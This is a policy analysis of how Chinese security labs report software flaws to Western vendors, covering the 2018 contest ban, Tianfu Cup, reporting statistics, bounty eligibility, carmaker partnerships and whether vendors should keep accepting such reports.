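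Chinese teams' run at Pwn2Own ended after 2017. That September, Zhou Hongyi, the head of Qihoo 360, said in an interview that Chinese hackers' successes abroad were "imaginary" and that their knowledge should stay in China. Late that year, the government told Chaitin, a security company that had just competed at Pwn2Own, to stop entering international hacking contests. In 2018 it barred Chinese research teams from foreign contests that involve unknown flaws in real products. The Tianfu Cup opened in Chengdu that November, and only Chinese teams compete in it.

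Benincasa believes Pwn2Own has suffered. In 2022 and 2023 nobody there tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel, which ended 15 years of attempts on Apple products. He argues that the absence of Chinese specialists explains this better than the phones suddenly becoming unbreakable. Their absence probably explains part of it, but the attempts on Apple products stopped four years after the ban began in 2018, so something else must have contributed. Phones had become harder to attack, and private buyers were offering far more for a working iPhone exploit than a contest could.

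For Western vendors, the greater loss is that the same skills now go into a contest whose results they may not see. In 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that an iPhone exploit from the first Tianfu Cup had been used against Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority in China, before Apple fixed the flaw two months after the contest. Leaked chat messages from i-SOON, a Chinese company that hacks for the government, also suggest that police or intelligence officials collect the flaws shown at the cup and pass them to provincial offices and contractors. The messages are informal talk between colleagues, but they are consistent with the iPhone case.

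But the cup's targets are changing. In 2021 its organizers offered so little for Chinese products, including a Xiaomi phone and an electric car, that nobody tried to break them. In 2023 they added many Chinese office programs and dropped the English version of the website, though the top prizes still went to attacks on Western products. Benincasa told Insurance Journal that Chinese contests, where teams had been asked to break into a Tesla, now also feature Chinese electric cars, phones and computers. He connects this to Beijing's policy of replacing American technology. If the trend continues, Chinese labs will have less reason to study Western products, and Western vendors will receive fewer reports from them, whatever the law requires.

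The 2018 limits did not restrict "capture the flag" events, in which teams solve puzzles or attack systems that the organizers built for the purpose. Every year from 2013 to 2023, between one and four Chinese teams reached the final of the best-known event, at DEF CON in the United States, and some later merged with foreign teams. China also hosts many such events, and an Atlantic Council study lists more than 120 hacking contests held there since 2004. Those built on puzzles generally admit foreigners, and Benincasa thinks this is because players don't have to reveal unknown flaws in real products.

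As in capture the flag, players in a contest on a supplied AI model find weaknesses in a system that nobody relies on, so neither government has a secret to protect. Chinese authorities have not said how they would treat such a contest, and a method that works on a supplied model may transfer to a commercial one, as the attacks on chatbots did. Still, researchers from both sides are more likely to be able to join this form of competition than any other.

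### Chinese reports to American vendors

Chinese researchers continued to report flaws through bounty programs and directly to vendors after the contest ban. From 2017 to 2023, they supplied 27% of the flaws that outsiders reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android team, by Benincasa's count. Researchers elsewhere supplied 59%, and 14% came from anonymous sources. He divides the period at the start of 2021, the year China's reporting rules took effect.

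| Vendor | Chinese share, 2017–2020 | Chinese share from 2021 | Chinese reports a month, 2017–2020 | Chinese reports a month from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Android) | over 50% | 35% | 19 | 19 |
| Microsoft | over 25% | 18% | 18 | 22 |
| Apple | about 15% | 28% | 6 | 11 |

The figures for Android and Microsoft run to the end of 2023, and those for Apple stop in January 2022.

Chinese researchers' share of reports fell at Google and Microsoft, but the number of their reports didn't. At Microsoft, they went from 18 reports a month, about a quarter of the total, to 22 a month, or 18%. This implies that the total rose from some 72 a month to about 122, so their share fell because other people reported more. At Apple, the total hardly changed, and Chinese researchers contributed more of it.

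This is only a rough test of the law because the figures are divided at January 2021 and the law took effect that September. Eight of the 36 later months for Android and Microsoft came before the law, as did eight of the 13 for Apple. The Apple figures therefore provide very little evidence about the law's effect. The Android and Microsoft figures are better evidence that it did not stop Chinese researchers from reporting.

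Scott and colleagues report worse results for Microsoft. Reports credited to Chinese organizations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, and stayed near that level until the data ended in early 2022. The actual number was 61% lower than the roughly 27 a month predicted by a statistical model based on earlier months and on reports from other countries. The model used only one outside predictor, though its designers recommend at least five, and the researchers call the result "moderately convincing".

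Eleven a month is hard to reconcile with Benincasa's 22. If both are right, the average from March 2022 to the end of 2023 must have been about 29 a month, well above the level before 2020. That is possible, because Cyber Kunlun became very active then. The two studies may also have counted differently. Scott and colleagues assigned countries only to organizations, so they did not count Chinese researchers who reported under their own names as Chinese.

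A few labs account for most of the drop.

| Company | Reports to Microsoft before July 2020 | Reports after |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |
| All Chinese companies | 1,090 | 230 |

Chinese companies other than Qihoo 360 and Tencent made 209 reports before July 2020 and 208 after. The earlier period covers several years and the later one less than two, so the companies' combined rate of reporting rose.

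Scott and colleagues rejected the idea that Microsoft's smaller rewards, rather than Qihoo 360's addition to the Entity List in June 2020, had ended the company's reports. Qihoo 360's numbers had already collapsed at the July reporting date, ten days before Microsoft's second cut. Three-quarters of the company's recent findings were of a kind Microsoft still paid well for, and nobody else stopped reporting them.

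Some of the lost reports may have kept arriving anonymously. For about five months after July 2020, reports without a named organization rose by roughly as much as the Chinese ones had fallen. Scott and colleagues suggest that Microsoft was working through a backlog from Qihoo 360 and preferred not to say so. If so, American sanctions took away the lab's public credit before Microsoft lost any information. The effect did not last. Anonymous reports made up 7% of the Microsoft reports Benincasa counted from 2021 to 2023, down from 23% in the four years before.

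As at Microsoft, the reports Google received shifted between companies when researchers changed jobs. When Han Zinuo moved from Qihoo 360 to the phone maker Oppo in 2020, Qihoo 360's reports to Android fell sharply and Oppo's rose. By the end of 2023, the leading Chinese contributors were Oppo for Android, Cyber Kunlun for Microsoft and the payments company Ant Group for Apple, whose record is shorter. A sanction on one company therefore did less damage than it first seemed, but a vendor that depends on so few people can still lose many of its bug reports when one of them changes jobs or loses interest.

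No comparable public count appears to cover the years since 2023. The decline that Recorded Future described in December 2025 fits Benincasa's numbers only if it is recent or mostly involves other vendors. All of these counts cover software flaws and include almost no reports of models being fooled, because vendors rarely accept such reports and so have nobody to credit.

### Which bounties a researcher in China can use

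Researchers living in China are normally eligible for bounties from Google and Microsoft. Under their 2025 terms, the two companies could not pay people on sanctions lists or residents of places under a broad American embargo, such as Iran and North Korea, but China is not under such an embargo. Both companies have paid Chinese researchers some of their largest rewards. In 2018, Google gave Guang Gong of Qihoo 360 $112,000 for an attack on its Pixel phone. In 2021, Microsoft gave researchers at the same company $200,000, its highest bounty at the time, for a flaw in its virtualization software.

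The second payment came after the United States had added Qihoo 360 to the Entity List. That list limits what American companies may send to a firm, but not what they may receive from it or pay it. Even so, a cautious legal department may worry that a technical discussion about a fix counts as an export. In January 2025, the Pentagon added Tencent to a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military. That listing doesn't prohibit private vendors from paying bounties either, but it gives them another reason to hesitate.

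OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to report to. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China and began blocking API access from there in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. A lab at Tencent or Baidu that isn't allowed to open an account can't test a chatbot within the rules. It could still report problems it found without an account, such as a flaw in published code. Both companies have also run their best-paid jailbreak programs by invitation or application, so they can turn someone down without giving a reason.

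Google doesn't offer its Gemini chatbot in mainland China either. In 2026, Google and Microsoft will probably accept and pay for a Chinese researcher's report, most easily when it concerns software anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic are largely closed to Chinese corporate labs in practice.

A lab also takes less legal risk under Chinese law if it reports directly to the maker rather than through an outside platform. Google and Microsoft receive reports themselves, while OpenAI and Tesla have used Bugcrowd and Anthropic has used HackerOne. A vendor that wants reports from Chinese labs could remove the legal doubt by publishing its own reporting address.

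Chinese researchers sometimes have to give their employers up to half of a bounty, according to Benincasa, so the advertised sums can overstate what they earn. But the alternatives at home are worse, since Chinese bounty programs often don't state their rewards or pay comparatively little, and Chinese companies that buy exploits pay less on average than foreign ones. In 2021 one bounty platform, which Scott and colleagues don't name, paid researchers in China $4.2 million on behalf of American companies, about 10% of all its payments.

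### Partnerships with BMW and Mercedes-Benz

Keen examined several BMW models from January 2017 to February 2018 and found 14 flaws: eight in the entertainment system, four in the unit that connects the car to the mobile network, and two in the gateway between the car's internal networks. It sent BMW a full report and withheld the technical details from publication while the company prepared fixes. In May 2018 BMW gave the lab a newly created research award, and the two discussed further joint work.

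Mercedes-Benz did much the same with Qihoo 360. Qihoo's Sky-Go team found 19 flaws in an E-Class sedan and reported them in August 2019 to Daimler, which then owned the brand. The two companies announced the fixes together that December, and the researchers explained the attack at the Black Hat conference in August 2020. Keen then studied a newer Mercedes entertainment system and published its results in May 2021, after Daimler confirmed them.

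Each case began as an ordinary report from the lab directly to the carmaker. The carmaker's response turned it into a partnership, with joint statements, agreed dates and public thanks. The lab gained recognition it could show to other customers, and the carmaker could influence what the lab published and when.

A partnership requires more trust than the other channels. For it to work well, the carmaker has to share designs or test vehicles, and the lab has to give up some of its freedom to criticize. Outsiders also have to take the result largely on faith, since the two companies that verified it both benefit from a favorable one. BMW and Daimler had reasons to accept the risk. China was a vital market for both, and by 2019 Chinese investors owned nearly 15% of Daimler. Ownership alone isn't enough, though, since Tesla dismissed Keen's false-lane attack even though Tencent held a stake in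 the company.

All these flaws were in software, so they don't show how either carmaker would have responded to the stickers. In a partnership, Keen and Tesla's engineers could have measured the false lane's success rate together on a test track and tried out Keen's proposed check for oncoming lanes. But if they had disagreed about the danger, Tesla would have had a say in whether anyone else heard about it.

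Such work has since become harder to arrange. A US rule of January 2025 bars carmakers from selling cars in the United States with certain connection and automated-driving software from Chinese-controlled suppliers, starting with the 2027 model year. A lab that only tests a car supplies no software for it, but if the lab also writes the fix, the carmaker may have to prove that the code falls outside the ban. The carmaker is safer accepting the report and writing the fix itself.

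### Whether to keep the channels open

The best argument for accepting reports from Chinese labs holds even if we assume the worst about their government. A vendor that refuses a report stays unaware of a flaw that the lab, and perhaps Chinese officials, already know about. Benincasa thinks Chinese researchers probably report the same flaws to both their authorities and Western vendors. If so, each report gives the vendor a chance to fix a flaw that a foreign intelligence service may already be able to use.

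The vendor also can't count on someone else to find the same flaw. The American research institute RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders would find about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. A study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris the same year put the rate for several large software programs at 15 to 20%. If a vendor refused reports from China, most of the flaws in them would still be unfixed a year later by either estimate.

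The main argument for narrowing the channels is that a vendor paying for one reported flaw also helps pay for the skills that will find the next one, which may be used to attack its customers. Benincasa writes that rewards from foreign contests and bounties helped China's best researchers sharpen their skills over the years, and that Western products were their favorite targets. Many work for companies that supply flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database. Tencent and Qihoo 360 are both in the top tier of suppliers, although he describes Tencent's relations with the government as more strained.

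The two sides disagree about whether Western rewards cause Chinese labs to find flaws they would otherwise miss. The 2018 ban is some evidence that they don't. Chinese teams lost access to Pwn2Own's prizes, yet they kept finding flaws in the same products for the Tianfu Cup and kept reporting about 19 flaws a month to Android. Large companies pay these researchers' salaries whether or not Google sends a bounty. But the ban left bounties in place, so we can't tell from it what would happen if they disappeared as well, and the low rewards in China suggest that foreign money matters to at least some researchers.

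A vendor that fears subsidizing attackers could stop paying Chinese labs and still read their reports. Keen's behavior suggests this might work with a rich corporate lab. Tesla paid nothing for the 2019 study, yet the lab's researchers sent it their findings from the 2021 follow-up. A freelance researcher who lives on bounties would be much more likely to sell the findings to someone else.

The value of Chinese reports to vendors also depends on whether they cover the flaws that Chinese hackers use. Benincasa asks why Chinese attacks on Western products remain so effective when vendors get so many reports from China. The attackers may be using different flaws, vendors and customers may be slow to install fixes, or the victims may have poor security in general. If attackers mostly use flaws that researchers have also reported, faster patching would make the attacks less effective, and losing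 the reports would be a serious mistake. If they use other flaws, the reports protect people less, though they still do no harm. Microsoft, Google and Apple have the records to test this by comparing the date of each Chinese report with the first known attack on the same flaw, but they have not published such a comparison.

On present evidence, a vendor risks more by refusing vulnerability reports than by accepting them. It has stronger reasons to be cautious about what it shares, such as early warnings, unreleased products and other researchers' attack details. In 2025, Microsoft limited its early warnings but continued to accept reports.

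Researchers have to query a chatbot to test it, but thousands of test questions and answers can also serve as training data for a competitor's model, and the vendor can't easily tell testing from copying. Giving a Chinese lab special access, with the usual limits and filters removed, would be riskier. A vendor could instead offer an older model and cap the number of queries, allowing enough to prove that an attack works but too few to copy much of the model. The vendor would then have to check whether the attack also works on its current model.
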